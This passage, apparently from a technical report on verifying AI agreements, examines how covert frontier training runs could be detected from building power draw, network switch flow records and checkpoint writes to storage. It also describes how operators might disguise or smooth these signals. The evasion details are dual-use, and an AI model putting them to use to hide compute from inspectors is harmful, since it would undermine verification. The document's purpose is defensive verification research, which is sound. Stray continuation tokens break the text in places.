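At that threshold, the tracker detected all 200 training windows with drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A fixed-frequency test, which looks for a peak in the average spectrum, detected 98% of the windows without drift but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

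Kimpson and colleagues also built a near-optimal test that was given the average spectra of both kinds of workload, which a real verifier wouldn't have. It detected every window at every level of drift. The tracker came within 0.04 of that result while assuming only that the cadence changes slowly.

Healthy runs probably drift much less than this. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik et al., 2025) reports iteration times from a Meta training run on more than 64,000 GPUs. The median was 18.8 seconds, and 90% of iterations took between 18.6 and 19.3 seconds, within 3% of the median. By comparison, a drift of 0.4 Hz around a cadence of 1 Hz is 40%. A fixed-frequency test might therefore do better on a smooth run than the simulation suggests. The tracker would be more useful when hardware is failing or the network is congested.

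### What the meter has to do

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 0.33, because a meter must take at least two readings per cycle to record the cycle properly. At two readings a second, the faster cycles appear at false, lower frequencies, where the tracker can still detect them. A meter that filters out these false frequencies would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

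Averaging matters because a reading that covers one full cycle includes the whole high phase and the whole low phase, so every reading comes out the same. For a cycle of frequency *f* and an averaging time of τ seconds, the part of the swing that survives is:

|sin(π*f*τ) ÷ (π*f*τ)|

When power draw rises and falls once per second, averaging over 0.1 seconds preserves 98% of the swing, averaging over 0.5 seconds preserves 64%, and averaging over a full second preserves none. The detection rate fell from 0.94 with half-second averages to 0.32 with one-second averages, even when the meter took 20 readings a second.

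The third condition is that the building's equipment between the chips and the meter must not suppress frequencies close to the cadence. When the simulated wiring removed at least 90% of the signal around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to between 0.45 and 0.63.

These requirements are modest, but existing meters may not meet them. In the Meta cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe, the racks' power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records them every few seconds. Utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. A verifier would probably have to install a meter, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a tamper-evident one that the verifier owns.

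### Accumulating evidence over a day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window means about three false alarms a day. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can wait and combine the results from many windows.

Kimpson and colleagues do this with a running total that they multiply by a new factor after every window. They first compare the window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run:

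p = (1 + number of those windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

They then turn p into the factor:

factor = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A window that outscores all 5,000 has a p of 0.0002 and multiplies the total by 35. A p of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and a p of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged. The lowest possible factor is 0.5, for a window that scores below all the others. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1,000. Two windows with the maximum factor are enough, so a run with a clear cycle could trigger the alarm within ten minutes.

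The threshold of 1,000 limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. If there is no large training run, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the factor averages 1. The total then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which by Ville's inequality has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever growing a thousandfold. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

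The guarantee depends on the windows being independent. In a real facility, equipment might raise the scores for weeks, and the test would build up evidence against an operator who is not training a model. The verifier would need to calibrate the test on recordings from that facility.

In tests, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the accumulating test still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In a small-scale experiment, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result with this disguise.

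### Other loads with a regular cycle

The tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a scientific-style program that repeated the same computation, an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves, and a load that ran complete training iterations but threw away each weight update. They tested three classifiers on these loads. Two combined the tracker's score with other features of the recording, and the third used the shape of the power waveform. All three flagged at least 97% of the recordings of every load.

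In the last case, the chips draw the same power whether they keep the new weights or discard them, so any method that relies on power will flag both equally often. Kimpson and colleagues designed the other cases to resemble training, so those cases don't show how often real facilities would trigger the detector.

Serving a model in rounds could produce a regular cycle without anyone intending it. In the Llama inference that Jain and colleagues recorded, each round took 3.2 seconds, which gives a frequency of 0.31 Hz, just inside the range the tracker searches. One chip's cycle wouldn't show up at a building's meter, but thousands of chips starting their rounds together might.

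Hardware can also produce a cycle. On the single A100, the card's own power-control loop caused an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Each card has its own controller, so in a cluster of N cards these oscillations should grow only with √N, while a synchronised training cycle grows with N. Across 10,000 cards, the oscillations would be a hundred times weaker relative to the training cycle than on a single card. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers list the frequencies each facility's own equipment produces, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments.

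A cycle also doesn't show how large a training run is. An agreement might allow fine-tuning or training below a threshold, and those runs produce a cycle too. To judge their size, the verifier would have to estimate the amount of computation from total energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, concludes that energy puts only a weak bound on the amount of computation if the operator is uncooperative.

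### How far the simulation matches real runs

Nobody has yet tested the tracker on a real facility. Ko and Zhu could check their model of training power draw only by comparing its general shape with published recordings and by asking researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta, who found it consistent with their experience. The model's 30% drop in power is cautious compared with the 80% drop Jensen and colleagues give for an H100, and a deeper drop would be easier to detect.

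The cadence is a more serious problem. Estimates of the time between swings differ widely:

| Source | Time between swings |
|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu, model | 0.7 to 2 seconds |
| Choukse and colleagues, large jobs in general | Under a second to tens of seconds |
| Uptime Institute, large training clusters | Every few seconds |
| Golden and colleagues, run on over 64,000 GPUs | 18.8 seconds per iteration |
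| Jensen and colleagues, published recording of a large job | 22 seconds between the deepest drops |

An iteration of 18.8 seconds repeats at 0.053 Hz, far below the 0.3 Hz at which the tracker's search begins. The 16-second frames are shorter than one such iteration, so they can't resolve its frequency. Power may also swing faster within a long iteration, because the chips process the batch in parts and communicate along the way. Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation in their recording between 0.2 and 3 Hz. It is not yet known whether those faster swings are regular enough for the tracker.

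Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A frame covering five iterations of 18.8 seconds would last 94 seconds, and a five-minute window would hold only five overlapping frames. The verifier would therefore need windows of perhaps an hour, which is still short compared with a run that lasts for months. Slow cycles would also be easier to measure, because one-second averages, which erase a 1 Hz cycle, would leave an 18.8-second cycle almost unchanged. The requirement of two readings a second therefore applies to the cadences in the simulation, not to every large run.

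The inference model has weaker support than the training model. Kimpson and colleagues based it on how serving software schedules requests but didn't compare it with measurements. Recordings by Wilkins and colleagues offer a partial check. In these recordings, when the number of requests stays the same, power in ordinary dense models varies almost at random from one quarter-second to the next. In mixture-of-experts models, each value depends more on the one before. That agrees with the slower variation in the simulation, but Wilkins and colleagues were building a planning tool and didn't look for false training cycles.

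Better data would help. Vercellino and colleagues have published recordings of training, fine-tuning and inference, but these come from the machines' own sensors. No one has yet tested a large cluster with an outside meter, though Kimpson and colleagues say they plan to.

### Power smoothing

No detector can find the training cycle if it doesn't reach the power meter, and data-centre operators now have strong reasons to remove it. Power grids have natural frequencies at which repeated changes in power draw build up into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues put these frequencies below 1 Hz for long transmission lines and at 1 to 2.5 Hz between neighbouring power plants. The power draw of training can rise and fall at the same frequencies.

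Ko and Zhu simulated seven data centres of one gigawatt each on a model of the western North American grid. Only a fifth of each centre's load fluctuated, yet the grid's frequency swung by up to about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough. Jensen and colleagues give the normal range in the United States as 59.9 to 60.1 Hz, so a swing of 0.2 Hz would span the whole range.

Grid operators can limit how fast a data centre's power draw changes and how much it varies at sensitive frequencies. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites recommended connection requirements that set such limits, and Jensen and colleagues report that some new data centres have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause. Companies therefore smooth their power draw for reasons other than concealment.

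One way to smooth the power cycle is to give the chips filler work whenever the training job pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses from a large Meta cluster's power draw and slowed the job by less than 3%. If they judged this from Meta's standard rack readings, which average power over a second, they could have missed a small remaining cycle of about that length. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar system for large training jobs in the company's cloud.

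Nvidia's recent chips can also smooth their power draw by keeping it above a minimum level while they wait. Other designs use batteries in the racks that charge when the chips pause and discharge when the chips compute.

| Method | Reported effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Ardestani and colleagues: training pulses removed | Less than 3% of training speed |
| Minimum power level in the chip | Choukse and colleagues: power stays above a floor of up to 90% of the rated level | 10.5% more energy, in a simulation with the highest floor |
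| Battery and filter in the rack | Jensen and colleagues: power changes by at most 10% of the rack's rating per second | Less than 1.25% of the price of a rack |

Scheduling may also help when several jobs of similar size share a site. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of waiting jobs by a few seconds so that their power swings partly cancel. This would not work for a single dominant run, because no other job is large enough to offset its swings.

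The simulation behind the tracker's detection rates includes none of this. Ko and Zhu modelled facilities without active smoothing, and Kimpson and colleagues left out any battery large enough to flatten the load. They acknowledge that such a battery would erase the signal at the meter.

A small battery might not smooth out the training cycle. In the design of Jensen and colleagues, the battery reduces a swing of frequency *f* (in Hz) by a factor of about 2π*f* ÷ 0.1, where 0.1 is the share of rated power by which the load may change each second. At 1 Hz the factor is 63, so a 30% swing shrinks to about 0.5%. For a 22-second cycle, the full formula gives a factor of only about 3, so the same swing shrinks to about 10%.

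The tracker compares each frequency with its neighbours, and the battery shrinks those too, so the cycle could still stand out. That depends on the meter's noise. Reducing the swing 63-fold reduces the power spectrum nearly 4,000-fold. In the simulation, the background around the training peak was only about 1,000 times as strong as the meter noise, so the background would fall below that noise, and the peak might too. A quieter meter could recover some of the lost signal.

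For batteries, the verifier also has a more direct remedy, which is to place the meter between the battery and the chips, where the power still rises and falls. A meter on the battery itself would work too, since the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the battery is inside the rack, the verifier needs access to the rack, which a meter on the building's supply doesn't require.

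Filler work and minimum power levels are harder to deal with because they smooth the power draw inside the chip, so a meter outside it can measure only the smoothed draw. An operator who declares only inference would have little need for either, so finding them in use would be a reason to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence because the feature now comes with the hardware. Smoothing the power also doesn't change the network traffic from the gradients that the chips exchange in every iteration.

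## Collective communication on the network

An operator who smooths a training run's power draw still has to send gradients from chip to chip. In a large run, much of this traffic passes through network switches, where it tends to form large bursts at regular intervals. Cloud companies already use these bursts to find faults in training clusters, but no published study appears to have tested whether the bursts distinguish training from serving. Such a test would have to include the heavy traffic that now comes from serving large models across several servers.

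### The main collectives

NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, part of the manual for its communication library, defines the collectives that large models rely on. Suppose chip A holds the numbers 1 and 2, and chip B holds 3 and 4.

| Collective | What it does | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | Adds up the chips' values and gives every chip all the sums | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Reduce-scatter | Adds up the values and gives each chip a different part of the sums | 4 | 6 |
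| All-gather | Gives every chip a copy of what all the chips hold | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All-to-all | Sends a different part of each chip's data to each chip | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |

A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce. In the example, the reduce-scatter leaves 4 on A and 6 on B, and the all-gather then gives both numbers to both chips.

In ordinary data parallelism, the chips sum their gradients with an all-reduce. Developers of large models often save memory by storing only part of the weights and of the optimiser's running averages on each chip. A reduce-scatter then gives each chip the summed gradients for its part. The chip updates that part, and an all-gather distributes the new weights. Training also uses all-to-all exchanges if the model has experts on different chips.

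Serving uses the same four collectives as training. According to *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), tensor parallelism in serving can involve all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather, while expert parallelism uses all-to-all. Knowing which collective ran therefore isn't enough to tell training from serving, and a switch doesn't record that information anyway. The communication software breaks each collective into separate transfers, and the algorithm it uses determines which chips exchange data, in what order and how much at a time.

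### The size of a gradient exchange

A common algorithm for all-reduce arranges the chips in a ring. With N chips, it works as follows.

1. Each chip cuts its gradients into N blocks.
2. Each chip sends one block to the next chip in the ring and adds the block it receives to its own copy. After N − 1 rounds, every chip holds the complete sum of one block. This is the reduce-scatter.
3. The chips pass the completed blocks around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them. This is the all-gather.

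A chip sends one block, or 1/N of the data, in each round. Over the whole exchange:

data sent per chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients

A model with 7 billion weights has 14 GB of gradients in 16-bit format. If 64 chips each hold a full copy of the model, each chip sends 2 × 63/64 × 14 GB, or about 27.6 GB, in every iteration. Over a link that carries 50 GB a second, this takes about 0.55 seconds. With more chips, the volume per chip hardly changes, because it cannot exceed twice the size of the gradients.

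If the developer also splits each copy of the model over several chips, a chip exchanges gradients only for the weights it holds, and N in the formula becomes the number of copies rather than the number of chips in the cluster. For example, if each copy of a model with 405 billion weights is split over 128 chips, each chip holds about 3.2 billion weights and sends up to 12.7 GB per iteration.

Splitting the weights across chips can add traffic. In the version that saves the most memory, the chips gather each layer's weights shortly before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. These gathers and the reduce-scatter of the gradients together move 3 × (N − 1) ÷ N times the size of the gradients, or 41 GB in the first example. This version also spreads the traffic over the whole iteration instead of concentrating it near the end.

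The volume of training traffic is normally the same in every iteration, because the number of gradients depends on the model and not on the text in the batch. Serving traffic varies with prompt length and the number of users. A constant volume at constant intervals would therefore be better evidence of training than a high volume.

Network traffic also has an advantage over power draw. If the developer overlaps nearly all of the exchange with computation, the power cycle becomes faint, but the chips still send the same amount of data.

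### Messages in tensor-parallel serving

A server that decodes with tensor parallelism also runs all-reduces, but on much smaller amounts of data. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of values in each message as the batch size times the model's hidden size, which is how many numbers represent one token inside the model. A batch of 64 users and a hidden size of 8,192 give 524,288 values, or about 1 MB in 16-bit format. In the paper's tests, messages ranged from 128 KB to 1 MB.

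These messages are frequent. In *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025) counted two all-reduces per layer and one more at the model's input. When a 32-layer Llama model with 8 billion weights answered a 128-token prompt with 128 new tokens, prefill took 65 all-reduces of 1 MB each and decode took 8,255 of 8 KB each. The counts and sizes were the same on two GPUs as on four. They sent one request at a time, so each decode message held the values for a single token, whereas a busy server would send larger messages.

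These small messages can add up to more traffic than training produces. A model with 80 layers needs 161 all-reduces for each decoding pass. With 1 MB messages and eight chips, each chip sends about 295 MB per pass. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 25 milliseconds per token, measured in a commercial chatbot service. At that speed, each chip would send about 12 GB a second. The training chip that sends 27.6 GB per iteration averages 2.8 GB a second if an iteration takes ten seconds.

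Most of this serving traffic never reaches a network switch. Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server because small messages are slow to send over a network. Singhania and colleagues model the time for a ring all-reduce as

time = 2 × (N − 1) × delay per round + 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × message size ÷ link speed

If each round has a fixed delay of 10 microseconds, the delays add 1.3 milliseconds to an all-reduce among 64 chips. That is negligible for a gradient exchange that takes half a second. For a 1 MB message, though, sending the data takes only 0.04 milliseconds, so the delays make up almost all of the total time.

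Splitting a model across servers slows inference. Xu and colleagues measured 0.86 milliseconds per token for a small model on four GPUs in one server, and 11.56 milliseconds on eight GPUs in two servers. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that communication between GPUs can take up 30% to 40% of decoding time.

Some models don't fit in one server, however. Singhania and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B on 16 to 128 GPUs, with four in each server, so the all-reduces had to cross the network. For long answers, tensor parallelism across servers was still faster than pipeline parallelism between them. They also wrote a faster all-reduce for small messages, which cut the total time for a batch by a factor of up to 1.72. Faster all-reduces make it more practical to serve a model with tensor parallelism across servers, and switches can record the traffic between them.

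### Regular bursts in training traffic

Earlier measurements of the bursts used smaller models. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, on a test network with a single switch. Long periods with almost no traffic alternated with series of bursts during the backward pass. The number of bursts in a series was related to the number of layers in the model, and the size of the bursts to the number of weights in each layer.

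They measured burstiness over an interval of length τ as

peak-to-mean ratio = most data sent in any interval of length τ ÷ (average rate × τ)

The ratio of peak to average traffic rate exceeded 60 to 1 for intervals as long as 5 milliseconds. The links carried at most 100 gigabits a second, so the average rate must have been below 1.7 gigabits a second. Luangsomboon and colleagues expected similar results for other image models of the same type but left open whether language models would behave similarly.

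Recordings from commercial clusters have since shown the same pattern in training large models. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba training cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs. Over 15 minutes, the network cards of a typical job showed regular peaks of up to 15 gigabits a second and were almost idle in between. Alibaba's monitoring averages traffic over each second, so the true peaks were much higher, close to the full speed of the link. The paper gives about 30 seconds as the typical length of an iteration.

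The SkeletonHunter system uses these bursts to work out how a customer has arranged a training job, information the cloud provider normally can't see. It computes how strongly each card's traffic varies at each frequency and how this changes over time. Cards that do the same part of the work in different copies of the model have nearly identical burst patterns, so the system can group them. The delays between the groups' bursts then show the order of the pipeline stages.

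SkeletonHunter also relies on each card having few communication partners. In one job with 512 GPUs, a card exchanged data with only nine others. Alibaba uses this to choose which network paths to test for faults. SkeletonHunter found network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall, but these figures don't measure how well it would detect training, because every job in the cloud was a training job.

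*FlowPulse* (2025) uses the same regularity at individual switches. In preliminary tests, the load on each switch repeated so closely from one collective to the next that even a small deviation revealed a faulty link. A verifier could look for this repetition at many switches at once, whereas a meter on the building's power supply gives only one combined signal.

### Reconstructing iterations from switch records

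*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the timeline of training jobs from switch records alone. The system is designed for a commercial platform where customers rent machines to run training jobs. The provider knows who has rented which machines but not how many jobs are running or which machines belong to each job. A verifier would be in much the same position.

The system works with flow records, which list each transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination, and the switches it passed through. The switches copy the relevant parts of the traffic to a separate server, which hardly affects the training jobs. The analysis has six steps.

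1. Take a short stretch of records, such as one minute, and put any two chips that exchanged data into the same group. If A exchanged data with B, and B with C, all three belong together.
2. Merge groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. A single job can first appear as several groups, because switches can't record the exchanges inside a server that connect them.
3. Look at the gaps between flows for each pair of chips. Gaps within an iteration are much shorter than the gap before the next iteration. A statistical method that detects sudden changes marks a boundary wherever it finds one with a probability above 95%.
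4. Count the different flow sizes within each iteration. If a pair's flows usually have only one size, label the pair as pipeline parallelism. Otherwise, label it as data parallelism. Pipeline stages pass on blocks of equal size, while the much larger gradient exchange usually splits into flows of different sizes.
5. Correct the labels by using the fact that data parallelism connects whole groups. If A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then the pair A and C must also belong to data parallelism.
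6. For each chip, mark the end of an iteration where a burst of gradient traffic ends.

Jiang and colleagues identified 19 training jobs in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and checked the results by hand with the teams that ran the jobs. They tested the labels on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, whose arrangement they knew. With one minute of data, the system labelled every pair correctly. Without the correction in step 5, accuracy was 96% with one minute of data and 99.61% with ten.

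On another job with 1,024 GPUs, the timeline matched the job's own logs and profiler measurements to within 0.3%, or at most 0.06 seconds for a 20-second iteration. Switch records can therefore time iterations very precisely when a run exchanges gradients across the network in every iteration.

However, the platform hosted only training, so Jiang and colleagues never tested whether the system can separate training from serving, or measured how often it would mistake a serving cluster for a training job. The 100% accuracy is for distinguishing data parallelism from pipeline parallelism within jobs that they already knew were training.

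Some of the steps would probably fail on a mixed cluster. Step 1 groups any chips that exchange data, whatever the purpose. In a serving fleet where every server can pass data to many others, it might combine thousands of chips into one group, even though they don't work in sync. Step 4 has only two possible labels, both for types of training, so it would label serving transfers of different sizes as data parallelism.

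The timing in steps 3 and 6 would be more useful to a verifier. In a large training run, thousands of chips should finish each iteration together, at nearly constant intervals. If iterations take 20 to 30 seconds, one minute of records contains only two or three, which is too few to establish a rhythm. A verifier could use an hour of records, which would contain more than a hundred.

### Serving traffic between servers

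Serving regularly generates network traffic through expert parallelism, moving cached data between servers, and loading the model's weights, and this traffic could complicate such a test.

Expert parallelism produces heavy, synchronised traffic. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of experts spread over 96 chips in 12 servers. Every layer with experts needs two exchanges, one in each direction, and the chips in the group have to keep pace with one another, much as they do in training.

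*Communicate the Change* (2026) estimated this traffic for 32 chips in four servers. On average, each token had to reach 2.73 of the three other servers. In a model with a hidden size of 2,048, the values for one token take up 4 KB, so each layer sends about 11 KB per token to other servers and receives about as much back. Over 48 layers, the traffic in both directions totals roughly 1 MB per token.

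All-to-all exchanges during decoding are much more frequent than gradient exchanges during training. If a decoding pass takes 25 milliseconds and the model has 48 layers with experts, a new round starts about every half millisecond. Monitoring that averages over a second would record a fairly continuous load. Training a mixture-of-experts model also produces all-to-all traffic, which can fill the quiet periods between gradient bursts and make the bursts harder to see.

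Moving cached data produces larger transfers. Many operators now run prefill and decode on different servers, so after processing a prompt, the prefill server has to send the cached attention state (the intermediate results for each token) to a decode server.

*ARK* (2026) simulated these transfers for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which needs 128 KB per token. They ranged from 125 MB to 6.7 GB and averaged 1.6 GB. At the simulated link speed of 100 gigabits a second, the average transfer takes 0.13 seconds and the largest 0.54 seconds, about as long as the gradient exchange in the earlier example. The prompts averaged about 13,300 tokens because the simulation deliberately included many long ones. At the 1,200 to 2,100 tokens that Azure users typically sent in May 2024, a transfer would be about 160 to 275 MB.

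A single transfer can therefore look like a gradient burst in size and duration, but it goes in one direction, usually between two servers, and starts whenever a prompt is ready. In a ring all-reduce, every chip sends and receives at the same time. Calabria and colleagues also expect thousands of simultaneous requests to add up to a sustained load of several terabytes a second, without the quiet periods that Liu and colleagues recorded in training jobs.

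Copies of a model that serve different users may also share cached data. *CALVO* (2026) describes services that use spare memory on many servers as a shared store. If a new request begins with the same long document as an earlier one, the server loads the cached results over the network instead of recomputing them. The paper predicts that this kind of serving will become common as applications grow more complex. Large services are becoming less likely to show little traffic between groups of servers, which may once have been a good sign of serving.

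Servers also have to load the model's weights before they can answer requests. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 GB in 16-bit format and takes about three seconds to send over a link of 50 GB a second. If an operator updates a whole fleet at once, thousands of chips receive the same data at nearly the same time. But servers normally load weights only when a copy of the model starts or the operator installs a new version, so this traffic shouldn't have a steady rhythm. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because it repeatedly sends new weights to the chips that generate text.

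| Traffic | Size | Participants | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange | Often gigabytes per chip | All copies of the model in a training run | Every iteration, with constant volume |
| Tensor-parallel decoding | 128 KB to 1 MB per message in Singhania and colleagues' tests | Chips that share one copy, mostly inside a server | Twice per layer for every token |
| Expert parallelism | Several kilobytes per token and layer | Chips that share a set of experts, such as 96 | Twice per layer with experts |
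| Cached attention state | 125 MB to 6.7 GB in *ARK*'s simulation | Usually one prefill server and one decode server | Whenever a prompt is ready |
| Weight loading | The size of the model | A store and the servers that need the weights | At a start or update |

### What switches can't record

A network switch records only traffic that leaves a server. Chips inside a server exchange data over direct links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, rather than the network. Tensor-parallel traffic usually stays on these links, and a training job that fits in one server may exchange all its gradients there. A verifier who relies on switches could therefore miss small training runs.

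The training jobs that network monitoring can miss are getting larger. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips by NVLink, so a job on dozens of chips can run without sending any gradients through the main network. A frontier run with tens of thousands of chips still has to use that network, unless the developer uses a training method that rarely synchronises the chips.

The records can also be misleading about where data came from. Liu and colleagues explain that communication software often moves data between chips inside a server before sending it out. If the first chip in one server has data for the second chip in another, it passes the data to the second chip in its own server, and that chip's network card sends it on. The switch records a transfer between the two second chips, although the data came from the first chip. This doesn't change the rhythm of the traffic, but it makes the job's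 arrangement harder to reconstruct.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tapping the connections between individual chips would be very hard, while tapping those between servers would be easier but would reveal less.

### The missing comparison with serving

The best evidence that network traffic could separate training from serving is indirect. Wu and colleagues built a system for finding faults in Alibaba's serving clusters because tools made for training didn't work there. Those tools rely on batch size and text length being fixed in training, so that iterations are much alike and chips can be compared directly. In serving, both vary too much. They ran their system on more than 1,700 copies of serving software that handled over 180 million requests a day, so their account reflects experience with large services. But the system records what happens inside the servers,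 and they didn't try to classify network traffic.

Calabria and colleagues also contrast training traffic, which they describe as large collectives at predictable intervals, with serving traffic, which comes in bursts that follow users' requests. Their draft proposes how to test networks for serving and reports no measurements of its own. It also shows why burstiness alone would be a poor way to distinguish the workloads, since both can have it. The distinction would have to depend on how regularly the bursts repeat and how many chips take part.

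As with power draw, workloads other than training may produce regular traffic. Batch inference can process equal-sized groups of requests one after another, which would make its traffic more regular than a chatbot's. Many scientific simulations alternate between computing and exchanging data at fixed steps, sometimes on thousands of chips.

The closest existing detector provides little evidence on this question because Rahman and Tajdari recorded traffic between each GPU and its host computer, not network traffic. The counters they used might register some gradient traffic in a larger cluster, since network cards often use the same type of connection. But their machines had at most eight GPUs each, and the GPUs in most data-centre machines of that size exchange gradients over NVLink, which those counters don't cover.

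Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI mostly use network monitoring to check operators' claims about their workloads, rather than to infer the type of workload from traffic patterns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the computation to check that the operator had described it truthfully. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures a cluster's traffic for later checks of this kind.

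Those methods need access to the data itself, which operators have strong commercial reasons to protect. A test based on timing and volume would need only flow records like those Jiang and colleagues used, which many providers of training platforms already collect. Researchers would have to measure its false-alarm rate on large serving fleets, including ones that use expert parallelism or separate prefill from decode, and on batch inference at full load.

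## Checkpoint writes to storage

Large training runs also periodically write checkpoints to storage. Serving does not need to, because a server that crashes can reload the same weights. Checkpoint writes are large and often regular, and ordinary storage logs can record them. But no published study appears to have measured how well these writes distinguish training from serving. The case for using them rests on engineering reasoning and on recordings from clusters already known to be training.

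### What a checkpoint holds

Much of a checkpoint consists of the optimiser's running averages. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, keeps two for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Developers also tend to train in mixed precision. The chips multiply matrices with 16-bit weights but apply each update to a 32-bit copy, because 16-bit numbers would round many small changes away. For a model with 405 billion weights, this gives:

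| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Average of the gradients | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Average of the squared gradients | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB |

The checkpoint also records details such as the position in the training data, which take up almost no space. It can leave out the gradients because the next iteration computes new ones. Serving needs only the 16-bit weights, so the checkpoint is seven times their size.

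Published sizes are close to this. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion weights, which is 14 bytes per weight. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses 5.29 TB for a model with 405 billion weights, or about 13 bytes per weight. Other formats are much smaller. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) stored the weights and both averages of a small Llama model as 16-bit numbers, which takes 6 bytes per weight.

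The size of a checkpoint doesn't depend on the number of chips. With data parallelism, every group of chips holds the same model, so the operator needs to save only one copy. A verifier can therefore estimate the model's size from how much data is written, which is hard to do from power draw.

Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, estimated the sizes of models trained by customers of the storage company VAST Data. Lockwood could see the writes that reached VAST's systems but not the GPUs. Lockwood used a clustering method to sort more than 85,000 checkpoints into 40 training runs, then divided the typical checkpoint size in each run by 14 bytes per parameter to estimate the model's size. Lockwood puts the uncertainty at around 15%. For a run that used the 6-byte format, however, the estimate would be less than half the true size.

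### How often a run should save

Saving too often wastes time on writing, while saving too rarely means losing more work when a chip fails. The standard compromise is the Young-Daly rule, which dates from 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let T be the time between checkpoints, *w* the time for which each save holds up training, and M the average time between failures. Then:

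time lost per failure = (M ÷ T) × *w* + T ÷ 2 + recovery time

The first term is the time spent on saves between two failures. The second is the work lost in a failure, which on average comes halfway between two checkpoints. Recovery time doesn't depend on T. The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

T = √(2 × *w* × M)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its 405-billion-weight model, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 186 minutes. If each save pauses training for one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. At that interval, the run would write 75 checkpoints a day, totalling more than 400 TB.

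Saves in Meta's run probably paused the chips for less than a minute. With one-minute pauses, saving and lost work would each take up about 5% of the time, before counting recovery, but Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Its storage system could sustain 2 TB a second, fast enough to write the whole checkpoint in about three seconds. A ten-second pause would shorten the best interval between saves to about 8 minutes.

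Larger clusters fail more often. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes. If each checkpoint paused training for one minute, the best interval between checkpoints would be about 8 minutes.

Other rules of thumb give different checkpoint intervals. MLCommons aims for 20 checkpoints between failures, or one every 9.3 minutes with 16,000 chips and one every 1.5 minutes with 100,000. Lockwood suggests ten, or about one every 15 minutes for a run like Meta's.

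### What storage systems record

Real runs often save less frequently than any of these rules suggest. The most detailed record is *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, which makes cluster-management software. It covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs training Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights. Each save wrote 1,295 GB, or about 12.7 bytes per weight, and took roughly 18 to 32 seconds. GPU utilisation stayed above 99% between saves and dipped briefly during each one. Storage traffic was close to zero between saves because the servers had already loaded their training data into memory.

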